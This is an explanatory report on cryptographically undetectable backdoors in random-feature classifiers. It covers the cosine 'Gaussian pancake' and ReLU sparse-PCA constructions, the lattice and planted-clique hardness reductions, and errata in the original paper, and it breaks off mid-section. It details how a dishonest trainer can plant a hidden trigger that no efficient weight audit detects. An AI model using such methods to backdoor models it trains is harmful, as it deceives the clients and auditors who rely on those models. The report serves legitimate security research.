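# White-box undetectable backdoors in random-feature networks

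## Random-feature models and what it means to hide a backdoor in their weights

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the person who planted it change the model's output by making a small change to the input. To everyone else, the model appears to work normally. For years, research on backdoors in neural networks went by trial and error, as researchers published attacks, then tests that caught them, then new attacks that evaded those tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the standards of cryptography. They defined a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient test can find it, and built backdoors that meet this definition, provided that certain well-studied computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their strongest guarantee holds even against a tester who has the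 complete network, including all its weights. They proved it for a simple kind of network whose first layer of weights is drawn at random and never trained.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company, which they name Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can check accuracy by running the classifier on labelled applications it has held back and counting the errors. But this check doesn't cover inputs that almost never appear in the bank's data, and Snoogle may have arranged for a slight, secret alteration to turn any refusal into an approval. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to adjust the last few bits of the amount they ask for.

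People now routinely use models that someone else trained. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point to public repositories such as Hugging Face, where any third party can publish a trained model and whoever downloads it can judge it only by its parameters.

A cautious bank could also dictate the training algorithm and the data, and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle used both. In the constructions that this report covers, Snoogle can meet all of these demands and still plant a backdoor, because it tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses.

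### Random features

The network takes an input x with D coordinates. Before looking at any data, the trainer draws m random functions ψ₁, …, ψₘ, the features, each of which turns x into a single number. The trainer never adjusts them afterwards. Every training example thereby becomes a list of m numbers, and the trainer fits one output weight per feature, w₁, …, wₘ, with any standard method for separating two classes by a hyperplane. The prediction is a sign:

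h(x) = sign( w₁ψ₁(x) + … + wₘψₘ(x) )

The sum inside the brackets is the network's score, and the score's distance from zero is the margin. Almost all the weights in such a network are random. For example, with D = 100 and m = 10,000, the first layer has a million random weights and the output layer has 10,000 trained ones.

The main construction uses random Fourier features, which are cosines of the form ψᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ,x⟩ + bᵢ)). The vector gᵢ has D independent standard Gaussian entries, ⟨gᵢ,x⟩ is its inner product with the input, and bᵢ is a phase drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

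The use of cosines goes back to Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, which aimed to speed up kernel machines. A kernel machine classifies a new input by comparing it with training inputs through a similarity function k(x,y), the kernel. With enough data it can approximate any decision boundary, but training uses a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, and at the time half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation. Rahimi and Recht replaced the table with random features whose products average out to the kernel, so a fast linear method can be trained on those features instead.

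The calculation is short. Evaluate one cosine feature at two inputs x and y, multiply the two values and double the result. Since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B), the product splits into two terms. The second still contains the random phase, and averages to zero. In the first the phase has cancelled, which leaves cos(2π⟨g, x−y⟩). Because g is standard Gaussian, ⟨g, x−y⟩ is a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x−y‖, the distance between the inputs. The average of cos(tZ) over a standard Gaussian Z is exp(−t²/2), so with t = 2π‖x−y‖:

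E[2ψ(x)ψ(y)] = exp(−2π²‖x−y‖²)

This is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.82 at distance 0.1, about 0.007 at distance 0.5, and roughly three in a billion at distance 1. With weights of unit variance, two inputs count as similar only if they lie well within one unit of each other, so users have to scale their data accordingly. Rahimi and Recht's scaling omits the 2π inside the cosine and gives the much wider kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/2).

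A single feature gives a very noisy estimate of the kernel, but averaging many features reduces the noise. Rahimi and Recht proved that on the order of D/ε² features, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the average within ε of the kernel simultaneously for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region. Goldwasser and colleagues set the width m by a rule of this kind, so an auditor has more first-layer vectors to examine than the input has coordinates.

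Random Fourier features can be much faster than an exact kernel machine, but they are sometimes much less accurate. On Adult, a classification dataset of 32,000 records, Rahimi and Recht got 14.9% test error in 9 seconds with 500 Fourier features, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset, the error was 11.6% with 5,000 Fourier features and 2.2% with the exact machine, which took 44 hours. The second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the cosine with the ReLU function max(0, ⟨g,x⟩), which is more common in modern networks.

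These networks are attractive for hiding a backdoor because the prescribed first layer has an exactly known distribution, that of mD independent standard Gaussian numbers. A dishonest trainer draws the first-layer vectors from a different, planted distribution that depends on a secret, but otherwise follows the prescribed procedure.

### The backdoor and its key

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate). Backdoor is itself a training algorithm. It draws examples from the same data source as the honest one, and it returns a classifier h̃ together with a key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ such that

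‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

for every x in some specified set of inputs. The number γ limits how much the attacker may alter the input, under whichever measure of size suits the application. In the random-feature constructions the key is simply a secret vector, and Activate adds it (in the ReLU case, a fixed multiple of it) to the input. The result is a triggered input.

A triggered input resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial examples also exist in networks that nobody has tampered with, and anyone who has the model can search for them. Geometry guarantees them to some extent. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that a random input in D dimensions very probably lies within a distance of order √D of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Producing a triggered input, by contrast, is supposed to require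 the key.

The definition, however, does not enforce that difference. Activate may use a full copy of the model, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark. Suppose that honest models have adversarial examples within distance γ and that a fast search finds them. Let Backdoor be honest training, and let Activate be the search. This pair meets every clause of the definition, and no test could detect it because the model is trained honestly. It also gives its owner no power that others lack. An undetectable backdoor is therefore a concern only to the extent that honest models are hard to fool, and how much the key helps beyond an ordinary search must be assessed separately.

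At the other extreme, suppose a training algorithm produces only networks with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor with respect to that algorithm, there are networks in which every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label, and no efficient test separates them from the robust ones. An efficient procedure that certified robustness by passing the honest networks and rejecting the backdoored ones would be such a test, so none can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore present their result as an obstacle to certifying robustness as well as to finding backdoors.

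### Undetectability

A distinguisher is an algorithm A that receives a sample from one of two distributions, P or Q, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference that the source makes to its answer:

| Pr[A(sample from P) = 1] − Pr[A(sample from Q) = 1] |

If a fair coin decides which distribution the sample comes from, the best guess based on A's output is correct with probability one half plus half the advantage. With an advantage of 0.02, that guess is correct 51% of the time.

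Cryptographers consider distinguishers that run in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed polynomial in a size parameter n bounds the number of steps. (For the networks here, n grows with the input dimension.) They call a distinguisher's advantage negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but n⁻¹⁰ is not. The definition uses polynomials because a tester with access to many fresh samples can repeat a test. Polynomially many repetitions turn an advantage of n⁻¹⁰ into near-certainty but leave a negligible advantage negligible. These definitions describe what happens as n grows, so they give no guarantee for a network of any particular size.

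Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage. They are statistically indistinguishable if this holds for every distinguisher, regardless of running time. The best advantage any distinguisher can achieve equals the total variation distance, which is ½∫|p − q| for densities p and q.

The random-feature backdoors are hidden only from efficient tests. A tester with unlimited time could try candidate keys one by one and check whether the first-layer vectors line up with any of them in a way that Gaussian vectors would not. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, later built a different type of backdoor that is undetectable even with unlimited computation. Its key can be used to find pairs of distinct inputs with almost the same output, and it is placed in a first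 layer that compresses the input, with m much smaller than D.

The statistical guarantee here does not imply the computational one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a total variation distance of about √(m/D), up to logarithmic factors, which tends to zero far too slowly to be negligible. They also give a fast test, which sums the squares of the first-layer weights, whose advantage comes close to this distance. Their backdoor therefore leaves a faint but measurable trace. Under the hardness assumptions, no fast test can detect the backdoors in the random-feature constructions with more than negligible advantage, though a test with unlimited computation would expose them.

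The central definition can now be stated exactly. Let Train be an honest training algorithm. A backdoor (Backdoor, Activate) is *white-box undetectable with respect to Train* if, for every data distribution and every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A,

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | is negligible in n,

where h is the model that Train returns, h̃ is the model that Backdoor returns, and A receives a complete description of the model (all weights and connections) but not the key. "White-box" describes what the tester can see and has nothing to do with the attacker's access. Black-box undetectability differs only in that A may query the model on inputs of its choice but may not look inside, and Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for any model whatever by means of digital signatures.

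The definition compares two distributions of models rather than classifying individual networks as clean or backdoored. Gaussian sampling can in principle produce weights arbitrarily close to any given set, including those a dishonest trainer delivered, so whether a network is backdoored depends on how it was produced. The probabilities are taken over all of the trainer's random choices, including the choice of key. The guarantee therefore allows a few keys to produce detectable backdoors, as long as the chance of drawing one is negligible.

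This comparison also covers everything a client can efficiently measure, such as accuracy on held-out data. If honest networks were usually accurate and backdoored ones were not, a client could distinguish them by counting errors. Undetectability therefore implies, without a separate proof, that the backdoored network performs as well as an honest one on the bank's validation set and that triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in the bank's data.

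A backdoor is undetectable only with respect to a reference training algorithm, Train. If Train itself draws its first layer from the planted distribution and discards the key, the backdoor is perfectly undetectable with respect to Train, but the result is worthless because a client who knew what Train did would never have agreed to it. The guarantee is interesting to the extent that people would use Train anyway.

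Papers since 2022 have compared backdoored models against different clean references. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses an arbitrary training method followed by program obfuscation, which scrambles the model's code while preserving what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this reference is somewhat contrived, because even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. Choudhary and colleagues work with ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Nobody can write down the distribution that the clean weights of such a classifier should follow, so they add Gaussian noise to the pre-trained weights and treat the noisy copies as the clean reference. Random-feature training avoids both problems, because people used it before anyone proposed to backdoor it and the distribution of its first-layer weights can be written in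 one line.

### Proof by reduction

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a fast test for these backdoors would also solve another problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe to be hard. Their result is conditional because no one knows how to prove outright that no fast test exists. All the undetectability proofs for random features start by turning a detector of backdoored models into a detector of planted weights.

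Suppose an efficient algorithm A tells backdoored networks from honest ones with advantage α. We then build a second algorithm, B, for the simpler task of deciding whether m given vectors, each with D coordinates, are standard Gaussian or come from the planted distribution with some unknown key.

1. B installs the m vectors as the first layer of a network and, for cosine features, draws the phases itself.
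2. B takes training examples from the data source and trains the output layer exactly as Train would.
3. B hands the finished network to A and repeats A's answer.

The network A receives has exactly the distribution that Train produces if the vectors were Gaussian, and exactly the distribution that Backdoor produces if they were planted. B's advantage is therefore also α, and B takes as long as one training run plus one run of A. So if no efficient algorithm can recognise planted vectors with more than negligible advantage, none can recognise backdoored networks either.

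The argument works because B never needs the key. A dishonest trainer uses the key only to draw the first layer, so B can complete the training in the same way whether the network is honest or backdoored. The proof would fail if the trainer later adjusted the output weights to make the key work better, because B could not reproduce that step. B can run any linear method for fitting the output layer, including one with precautions against adversarial examples, so the choice of method doesn't affect the argument. Bogdanov and colleagues use the statistical counterpart of this step, the data processing inequality, by which applying the same processing to two samples cannot increase the total variation distance between their distributions.

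The hardness assumption must ensure that all m planted vectors look Gaussian together, not just individually, because A receives all of them and they share one key. This must hold at a width large enough for the network to learn anything.

A second step links recognizing planted vectors to an older problem. For cosine features, this is a family of problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which also underlies much of post-quantum cryptography. For ReLU features, it is the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. Neither step involves Activate. Showing that the key flips the prediction requires a separate argument, which depends on how the planted vectors are built.

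## The cosine-feature construction, step by step

To backdoor a cosine-feature network, a dishonest trainer wants a vector that reverses the sign of every feature when added to an input. Reversing all m features also reverses the sign of the score, which flips the prediction. In an honest network with many features, almost certainly no vector of modest length does this. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick the vector first, as the key, and then draw first-layer weights to fit it.

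The construction consists of six short algorithms. Three make up honest training: a generic routine that draws m random features and fits output weights to them, a sampler for a single cosine feature, and a routine that sets the width and calls the other two. The other three are for the dishonest trainer: a different sampler, a routine that draws a key and runs the same generic training with that sampler, and an activation step that adds the key to the input.

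| Step | Honest trainer | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Key | None | Random vector of length 2√d, zero outside d randomly chosen coordinates |
| First-layer vectors g₁, …, gₘ | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian, except that each inner product with the key is close to a half-integer |
| Phases b₁, …, bₘ | Uniform between 0 and 1 | The same |
| Output weights w | Any efficient method for fitting a hyperplane | The same |
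| Afterwards | Nothing | Adds the key to an input to flip its prediction |

Both trainers use the same width, proportional to D·log(D/εδ)/ε². Here ε is the acceptable error in the features' approximation of the kernel, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that error.

The paper's listing for the planted sampler misprints the feature as cos(2π⟨g,x⟩ + b), with b outside the factor 2π. The proof uses the correct form, cos(2π(⟨g,x⟩ + b)). A trainer who copied the listing literally would in effect use phases between 0 and 0.16 instead of between 0 and 1, and anyone could detect the backdoor by inspecting the phases.

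### Layers at the half-integers

A cosine feature has the form cos(2πθ), where θ = ⟨g,x⟩ + b is measured in full turns. The feature repeats when θ grows by 1 and changes sign when θ grows by ½. Adding the key to the input changes θ by ⟨g,key⟩. To flip the sign of every feature, the trainer therefore wants this inner product to be close to a half-integer (…, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, …) for every first-layer vector g.

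This backdoor depends on the inner products being close to a whole number plus one half. *Backdoors in ML Models*, Choi and Wu's (2026) notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, one of the backdoor's four inventors, describes the same construction but with inner products close to whole numbers. In that version, adding the key to an input leaves every feature as it was, so the key holder gets pairs of distant inputs with the same output, which is a different kind of attack.

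Take first the simpler case in which the key touches every coordinate, so that D = d. The trainer draws a uniformly random direction in d dimensions and gives the key ω the length γ = 2√d along it. The planted vectors then have a density proportional to

exp(−‖g‖²/2) · Σₖ exp( −(⟨g,ω⟩ − k − ½)² / 2β² ),

where k runs over all whole numbers and β is a small positive number. The first factor is the ordinary Gaussian density. The second is a comb, with one narrow bump of width β around each half-integer value of ⟨g,ω⟩, and it is nearly zero in between.

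Vectors g with the same inner product ⟨g,ω⟩ lie on a hyperplane perpendicular to the key. The comb therefore concentrates the Gaussian distribution into parallel layers, about 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick. The distribution stays exactly Gaussian in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the key. Researchers call it "Gaussian pancakes" because of this shape.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, defined the evenly spaced version with layers at the whole numbers. They start from continuous learning with errors (CLWE), the problem of telling Gaussian vectors labelled with a noisy hidden projection, taken modulo 1, from Gaussian vectors with random labels. Keeping only the vectors whose label is close to 0 gives pancakes at the whole numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues keep those with labels close to ½ instead. This is a harmless change, because adding ½ to every label, modulo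 1, turns one case into the other and leaves random labels random. (Bruna and colleagues use a "standard" Gaussian with variance 1/2π, so their formulas need rescaling before they match the density above.)

Sampling is easy for someone who knows the key. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, complete the square in the exponent and get an exact recipe:

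1. Choose a half-integer c with probability proportional to exp(−c²/2(β² + γ²)).
2. Draw the component of g along the key's direction from a Gaussian with mean γc/(β² + γ²) and standard deviation β/√(β² + γ²).
3. Fill the remaining directions with standard Gaussian noise.

For example, let d = 10 and β = 0.0001. The key has length 6.3, the layers are 0.16 apart, and each is about 0.000016 thick. An honest vector's inner product with the key would be Gaussian with standard deviation 6.3. The planted inner products follow the same broad bell curve but lie very close to half-integers. About 96% of them fall in the 26 layers from −12.5 to 12.5. The layer centres differ from half-integers by about one part in four billion, far less than the layers' thickness.

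One can picture a planted vector as an honest one that the trainer has moved along the key's direction until its inner product reached the nearest half-integer. Vectors made this way have almost, but not exactly, the distribution above. The trainer moves each vector by at most ½ ÷ γ, which is 0.08 here. This is a small change, since a first-layer vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10.

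The layers need some thickness. With β = 0 the backdoor would work perfectly, but Bruna and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the hidden direction in that case. Goldwasser and colleagues set β = d⁻ⁱ for a constant i, which is small but not too small for the hardness results. A Gaussian tail bound then controls how far an inner product strays from its half-integer:

Pr[ deviation > τ ] ≤ exp(−τ²/2β²)

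With τ = d⁻ᵇ for a constant b smaller than i (b without a subscript is an exponent here, not a phase), the right-hand side is negligible in d. In the example, τ = 0.001 is ten times β, and the bound is about 2 × 10⁻²². The chance that any of 10,000 first-layer vectors strays that far is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. In the paper, the exponent lacks its minus sign, so the printed bound is always above 1 and therefore uninformative. The printed variance, β⁻²ⁱ, should be β², which equals d⁻²ⁱ. The argument holds once both errors are corrected.

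### Confining the key to a few coordinates

A key that touches every coordinate would change the input conspicuously, so Goldwasser and colleagues use padding to confine it to d of the D coordinates. The trainer picks these d coordinates at random, puts the entries of ω there, and sets the rest of the key to zero. For each first-layer vector, the trainer draws a d-dimensional pancake vector, puts its entries at the same d coordinates, and fills the other D − d with fresh standard Gaussian numbers. The key is zero at the padded coordinates, so the inner product of the long vectors equals that of the short ones and stays close to a half-integer.

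Padding also preserves undetectability. Suppose a fast test could distinguish padded pancakes from Gaussian vectors. Someone given d-dimensional vectors of unknown origin could then choose d coordinates to hold them, pad the rest and run the test. Padding turns Gaussian vectors into longer Gaussian vectors and pancakes into padded pancakes, so the test would distinguish the original vectors with the same advantage as the padded ones.

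This argument does not depend on the coordinates being random. It also works for a set that the trainer fixes beforehand, so a dishonest trainer could choose the fields of a loan application that customers can most easily alter.

The argument limits how small d can be. Goldwasser and colleagues take d = D^(1/c) for a constant c of the trainer's choosing, so any test that runs in time polynomial in D also runs in time polynomial in d. If d grew only as fast as log D, a test polynomial in D could take time exponential in d, and the hardness assumption does not rule out such tests. The proof also does not show that padding adds any hardness, so for a network with a million inputs and a key on 100 of them, it guarantees only the difficulty of a 100-dimensional problem. The running example, with d = 10, only illustrates the arithmetic, since lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy.

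The paper's lemma about sparse pancakes requires inner products within D⁻ᵇ of a half-integer, but its padding proof only guarantees d⁻ᵇ, which is larger. Starting from thinner layers fixes this small mismatch. If the d-dimensional pancakes are accurate to d⁻ᵇᶜ, the padded ones are accurate to D⁻ᵇ, because D = dᶜ.

### The sign flip of one feature

Take a single planted feature and write its inner product with the key as k + ½ + η, where k is a whole number and η is the small deviation from the half-integer. At the triggered input the feature equals

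cos(2π(θ + k + ½ + η)) = cos(2π(θ + η) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(θ + η)).

The second equality holds because an odd multiple of π is an odd number of half turns, and each half turn reverses the cosine's sign. If η were zero, the feature would change sign exactly. Otherwise, the angle is off by 2πη, and since the cosine never changes faster than its angle, the new value differs from −cos(2πθ) by at most 2π|η|.

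Suppose that θ = 0.10 at the original input, so the feature is cos(36°) ≈ 0.809. If the key adds exactly 3.5, θ becomes 3.60. The three whole turns don't affect the cosine, so the feature becomes cos(216°) ≈ −0.809. If the key adds 3.51 instead, the feature becomes cos(219.6°) ≈ −0.77. This differs from an exact sign flip by about 0.039, which is within the bound of 2π × 0.01 ≈ 0.063.

The printed proof omits the factor 2π and so bounds the error by the deviation itself. In this example that bound would be 0.01, but the true error is almost four times as large. Since 2π is a constant, slightly thinner layers compensate for the missing factor.

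η depends only on the weights and the key, not on the input or the phase. So if all m inner products are close to half-integers, the same key flips all features at every input, including inputs that the trainer has never seen. Subtracting the key works as well as adding it, because the negative of a half-integer is also a half-integer. Adding the key twice undoes the flip, up to errors twice as large.

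With honest weights, the inner products take arbitrary values. One feature's phase might gain 3.2 turns, which changes its value from 0.809 to −0.309, while another's gains 3.9 turns, which changes its value from 0.809 to 1. The features still change, but not in a coordinated way.

### From one feature to the score

Let s(x) be the network's score, the weighted sum of its m features. At a triggered input it becomes

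s(x + key) = −s(x) + Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the error in the i-th feature's flip and is at most 2πτ in size. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Goldwasser and colleagues scale the output weights so that ‖w‖ = 1, which changes no prediction because only the score's sign counts. The error vector has m entries, so its length is at most 2πτ√m, and therefore

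| s(x + key) + s(x) | ≤ 2πτ√m.

The prediction is certain to flip if the margin |s(x)| is larger than 2πτ√m.

For a network with m = 10,000 features, the bound is 628τ. No score can exceed √m = 100, and a typical score would be about 0.7 if the output weights were unrelated to the input. With τ = 0.1, the bound is 63, so it guarantees a flip for hardly any input. With τ = 0.001, it is 0.63, about the size of a typical score. With τ = 0.00001, it is 0.006, and the guarantee covers all inputs except those very near the boundary.

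The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors line up perfectly with the output weights. If the errors were independent of the weights and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them would cancel, and the total would be roughly √m times smaller. Independence isn't guaranteed, because the trainer fits the output weights after drawing the first layer, so they may depend on the deviations. In practice the bound seems pessimistic, because when Collins and colleagues ran the construction with layers much thicker than the bound calls for, the key still flipped most predictions.

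### The margin assumption

To turn this bound into a theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues make an assumption about the routine that fits the output layer. For every data distribution and every width m, it must return weights of length 1 that give every valid input a margin above m⁻ᵃ, for some constant a > 0. The assumption does not require accuracy, so the network may put an input in the wrong class as long as it does so by this margin.

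Taken literally, this assumption is strong. The score is a continuous function of the input, so if the valid inputs form one connected region and the network predicts both classes within it, the score must be zero somewhere in the region, and the assumption fails there. Restricting the inputs to a finite set may not help. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and if their scores are spread at all evenly, the smallest margin will be closer to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ than to any inverse polynomial. The assumption is plausible mainly when the valid inputs fall into well-separated groups.

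Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to claim the backdoor only for inputs with a sufficient margin, which their definition of a backdoor allows. This seems the more useful reading of the theorem. If the scores in the example above followed a bell curve with standard deviation 0.7, a threshold of 0.006 would exclude about 0.7% of inputs.

The other option is to add an ordinary search for adversarial examples to the activation step and use it on inputs close to the boundary. The paper calls the need for the assumption ironic, since the inputs it excludes are the easiest to push into the other class by standard means.

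The trainer must also choose layers thin enough for the margin. With deviations of at most D⁻ᵇ and margins of at least m⁻ᵃ, the flip is certain if

2π√m · D⁻ᵇ < m⁻ᵃ, or equivalently Dᵇ > 2π · m^(a+½).

The paper instead requires b > a + 10, on the grounds that m is at least D. But the proof needs an upper bound on m, not a lower one, because a larger m raises the total error and lowers the guaranteed margin. Suppose the client wants accuracy ε = 1/D, so the width is about D³ (ignoring the logarithm), and a = 6. For large D, the correct condition is then b > 19.5, so b = 17 satisfies the paper's condition but leaves an error bound larger than the margin.

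Collins and colleagues noticed this gap and showed how to close it. The theorem already takes D, 1/ε and log(1/δ) to be polynomially related, so the width is at most some fixed power of D, and a large enough constant b always exists. (Their own rearrangement of the inequality has a sign error, with ½ − a in the exponent where a + ½ belongs. They also leave out the 2π.)

The theorem still holds after the correction, because the hardness results allow any constant b. In practice, as Collins and colleagues also point out, the trainer has to fix the thickness of the layers before training, when the margins are not yet known. A cautious trainer would make the layers much thinner than seems necessary.

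### The theorem and its proof

Goldwasser and colleagues use these pieces to prove their main result for cosine features. If the training routine satisfies the margin assumption, then for every data distribution and any constant whole number c, the construction is a backdoor whose key changes at most D^(1/c) coordinates and has Euclidean length 2D^(1/2c). The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to honest random-Fourier-feature training if at least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, or finding a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

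For an input with a million coordinates, c = 2 gives a key on 1,000 coordinates with length 63, and c = 3 gives a key on 100 coordinates with length 20. A larger c shrinks the key further, but the construction then relies on a lower-dimensional lattice problem. Whatever the value of c, the key still changes each coordinate it touches by about 2 (root mean square), on a scale where the weights have unit variance.

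Goldwasser and colleagues compare the key's length with a length of about √D, at which ordinary adversarial examples are bound to exist. For a million coordinates, that is about 1,000. The comparison makes the key look more useful than it is, since Bogdanov and colleagues note that an efficient outsider can outperform the key holder in this construction.

The key is also easy to steal. Activating the backdoor adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the two and add the difference to any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback compared with their signature-based backdoor, where seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones.

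The first half of the proof combines the sign flip with the bound on the score to show that the key works. The only source of failure is the random draw of the first layer. Each of the m inner products is too far off with negligible probability, and m is polynomial, so with overwhelming probability all of them are close enough.

The second half is the reduction from the previous section. Anyone who has the m first-layer vectors can complete the model without the key, so seeing the full model gives an efficient tester no advantage over seeing the vectors alone.

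The training data don't change this, because whoever completes the model has them too. Asking for the random Gaussian numbers used in the first layer doesn't help the client either. The trainer can present the planted vectors as those numbers, and the vectors are already part of the model.

The reduction needs a statement about all m vectors together, but the lemma that supports this half compares the planted distribution with the Gaussian one as if the tester saw a single vector. The single-vector statement is almost trivial, because the key's direction is random and so a single unpadded pancake vector points in a uniformly random direction, just as a Gaussian one does. Bruna and colleagues' hardness result covers the stronger statement, because they define their problem with a secret direction that stays the same for all samples.

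## The ReLU-feature construction and the planted clique assumption

The cosine backdoor works because a cosine repeats, so a shift of half a turn reverses the sign of every feature. The ReLU function max(0, z) doesn't repeat and is never negative, so no shift can reverse its sign. In an appendix to their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a different backdoor for ReLU networks, in which the dishonest trainer slightly raises the variance of the first-layer weights along one secret direction. Moving an input in that direction then makes the features larger on average. The hardness assumption also changes, from lattice problems to the planted clique problem. They offer this construction to show that the method is general, but they don't try to optimize it and only sketch the proof.

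### A network with one trained number

The honest trainer draws m standard Gaussian vectors g₁, …, gₘ, averages the features ReLU(⟨gᵢ,x⟩) and compares the average with a threshold τ:

h(x) = sign( (1/m) Σᵢ ReLU(⟨gᵢ,x⟩) − τ )

The threshold is the only number that depends on the training data.

For a fixed input x, the inner product Z = ⟨g,x⟩ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ = ‖x‖. Half the time Z is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. The other half of the time it outputs |Z|, which averages σ√(2/π). Therefore

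E[ReLU(Z)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

In a wide network, the average is close to 0.4 times the length of the input, whatever its direction. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that all inputs have length 1, which puts every average near 0.399. With m = 10,000, the average for a typical input differs from this value by about 0.006. A threshold within that band classifies inputs by chance variation in the random draw, and a threshold outside it puts nearly all of them in one class. If the inputs differ in length, the network can separate long ones from short ones but can learn little else.

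Goldwasser and colleagues call this a reasonable heuristic for choosing a boundary, or a starting point for further training. But a bank seems unlikely to order such a classifier, so it matters little that the backdoored version can't be distinguished from it.

They add that the argument also covers unequal output weights, as long as the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are spread over many features. The argument fails for an ordinary trained output layer, which has weights of both signs, because the positive and negative contributions largely cancel if all features grow by a similar amount. The cosine construction doesn't have this problem.

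### Raising the variance along the key

The dishonest trainer picks a secret unit vector ν with d non-zero coordinates (the literature on this problem writes k for that number), then draws the first-layer vectors from the Gaussian distribution N(0, I + θννᵀ), with θ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to drawing each vector honestly and stretching its component along ν by a factor of √(1+θ), leaving the other directions unchanged. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λν to the input, for a fixed number λ.

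Take an input of length 1 that has almost no component along ν, as is typical when an input is spread over many coordinates. At the triggered input, the inner product ⟨g, x + λν⟩ is Gaussian with variance

σ² = 1 + λ²(1 + θ),

and the average feature rises from 0.399 to 0.399σ. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, for example, σ² is 9 and the average triples to about 1.2. Since the threshold must lie near 0.4 to be of any use, this is more than enough to push the input into the positive class. (Most of the rise comes from the term λ², which a random shift of the same length would produce in an honest network too.)

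The backdoor can only raise the average. Adding λν and subtracting it both have this effect, because the average depends on the variance of the inner product and not on its sign. Snoogle could therefore turn refusals into approvals, but not the reverse.

The proof sketch is loose in places. Goldwasser and colleagues use the lower bound σ ≥ λθ and conclude that λ > 1/θ is long enough. They leave out the factor 1/√(2π) when they compare the average with the threshold, but the bound is generous enough that the conclusion still holds for any realistic threshold. They also say the perturbation has length at most 1, which contradicts λ > 1/θ because θ is at most 1. A triggered input therefore differs from the original by more than the original's length.

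Undetectability follows from the same reduction as before, because setting the threshold doesn't require ν. What must be hard this time is the sparse PCA problem, that of telling N(0, I) from N(0, I + θννᵀ) with a sparse ν. (Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions in which data vary most.)

### Hidden cliques

In the planted clique problem, someone draws a random graph on N nodes by connecting each pair independently with probability 1/2. They may then pick K nodes at random and connect them all to each other, forming a clique. The task is to tell from the graph whether they planted the clique.

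A random graph also contains cliques, but with high probability the largest has only about 2 log₂ N nodes, or about 27 for N = 10,000. A larger clique indicates planting, so a tester could look for one by examining every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ N nodes. This takes N^O(log N) steps, a quasi-polynomial number, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The search is still infeasible in practice, since 10,000 nodes have about 10⁸⁰ subsets of size 27.

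Fast algorithms start to work when K reaches about √N, or 100 in this example. At that size, the clique detectably changes the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. Somewhat larger cliques can also be detected from the number of connections per node. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds for cliques much smaller than √N.

The conjecture had not been refuted as of autumn 2026. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, found faster algorithms, but only for cliques whose size is a constant multiple of √N. Their algorithms find cliques larger than 0.33√N in about N^2.37 steps and cliques of 0.076√N in about N^4.2, and the exponent keeps rising as the cliques get smaller. They report that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques that become vanishingly small compared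 with √N. They also list families of algorithms that provably fail in that range, including statistical-query algorithms and tests based on low-degree polynomials.

Cryptographers still build on the planted clique conjecture. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) constructs public-key encryption from it and a second assumption about noisy linear equations. The construction requires planted clique to be hard even for algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time. The known quasi-polynomial search doesn't rule out this hardness.

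### From cliques to Gaussian vectors

Transferring this hardness to sparse PCA requires a fast procedure that, without being given the clique's location, turns a purely random graph into Gaussian vectors and a graph with a hidden clique into planted ones.

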